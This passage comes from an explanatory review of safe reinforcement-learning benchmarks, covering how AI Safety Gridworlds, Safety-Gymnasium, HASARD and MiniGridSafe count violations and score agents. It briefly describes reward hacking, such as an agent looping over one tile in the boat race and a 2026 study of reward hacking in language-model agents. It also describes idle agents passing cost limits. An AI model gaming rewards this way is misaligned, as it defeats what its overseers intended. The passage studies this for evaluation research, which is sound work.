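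Leike and colleagues trained 20 agents for each test but removed the worst-performing quarter of the runs. They explain that A2C, one of their two algorithms, was unstable because its policy occasionally collapsed, and that removing these runs greatly reduced the variation in the results. Removing them makes it easier to see how the algorithm behaves when learning works. But if a method produced a dangerous agent in one run out of five, the average could exclude all of those runs. A safety comparison should show each run separately, or at least report the worst.

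### What the test suites count

Researchers who don't want to define their own catastrophes can use a test suite, a set of environments with predefined violations. Leike and colleagues' suite covers eight problems on grids of at most 10 by 10 cells. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) provides simulated robots that navigate, push boxes and press buttons. Tomilin and colleagues' HASARD uses Doom, and Pranger and Könighofer's MiniGridSafe uses grid worlds.

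| Suite | Examples of violations | When an agent counts as safe |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Gridworlds (2017) | entering water or lava, trapping a box in a corner | it scores well on the hidden performance function |
| Safety-Gymnasium (2023) | touching a pillar, entering a hazard zone, moving a vase, going too fast | its expected total cost stays within a limit |
| HASARD (2025) | collecting poison, standing in lava, harming neutral characters | its average cost stays within a limit |
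| MiniGridSafe (2026) | entering lava, being caught by an adversary | it never reaches an unsafe state, or does so with at most a chosen probability |

The suites differ in whether they count violations during training. In one of the Gridworlds, a robot that isn't waterproof has to cross an island without entering the water, even while it is learning. It receives its distance to the nearest water at every step. HASARD's main results average the last ten measurements of each run, so they describe the finished agent and leave out most of the violations that occur during learning.

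HASARD also measures how severe a violation is. In one environment, the agent climbs down into a cave. It loses no health for falls of up to 96 units and 0.1 health points for each further unit. In another, the agent shoots explosive barrels, and the cost is the number of neutral characters killed plus 0.04 for each health point the agent loses. Losing 25 health points therefore adds as much to the cost as killing one neutral character, and the total doesn't show which happened. A designer who considers only one of these a catastrophe would have to count it separately.

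HASARD has a stricter version for outcomes that must never happen, in which violations have immediate consequences. For example, touching lava ends the episode instead of removing one health point per time step.

MiniGridSafe is the best of the four for testing rules when outcomes are random, because it has slippery tiles, sticky actions and adversaries that patrol, wander or follow the agent. But the automatically generated model always matches the environment, so the standard tests can't measure how a shield performs when its model is wrong.

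Two papers from 2026, *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* and *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, adapt AI Safety Gridworlds for newer kinds of agents. Adaptations can change what a test measures. In the original boat race, an agent can earn as much reward by moving back and forth over one tile as by sailing around the track. In the version that *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* describes, cheating earns a visible reward of −5 and sailing properly earns 10. An agent that only maximises reward has no reason to cheat in this version, so passing it is weaker evidence of safety.

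The suites also differ in how they score a motionless agent. An agent that stays in a safe place can satisfy the cost limit in Safety-Gymnasium and HASARD, as well as MiniGridSafe's requirement never to enter lava, and only its low reward reveals the problem. In AI Safety Gridworlds, the safety score itself usually falls when the agent does nothing. Of the four suites, AI Safety Gridworlds is therefore the most likely to give a low safety score to a Mario agent that runs against a pipe until time runs out.
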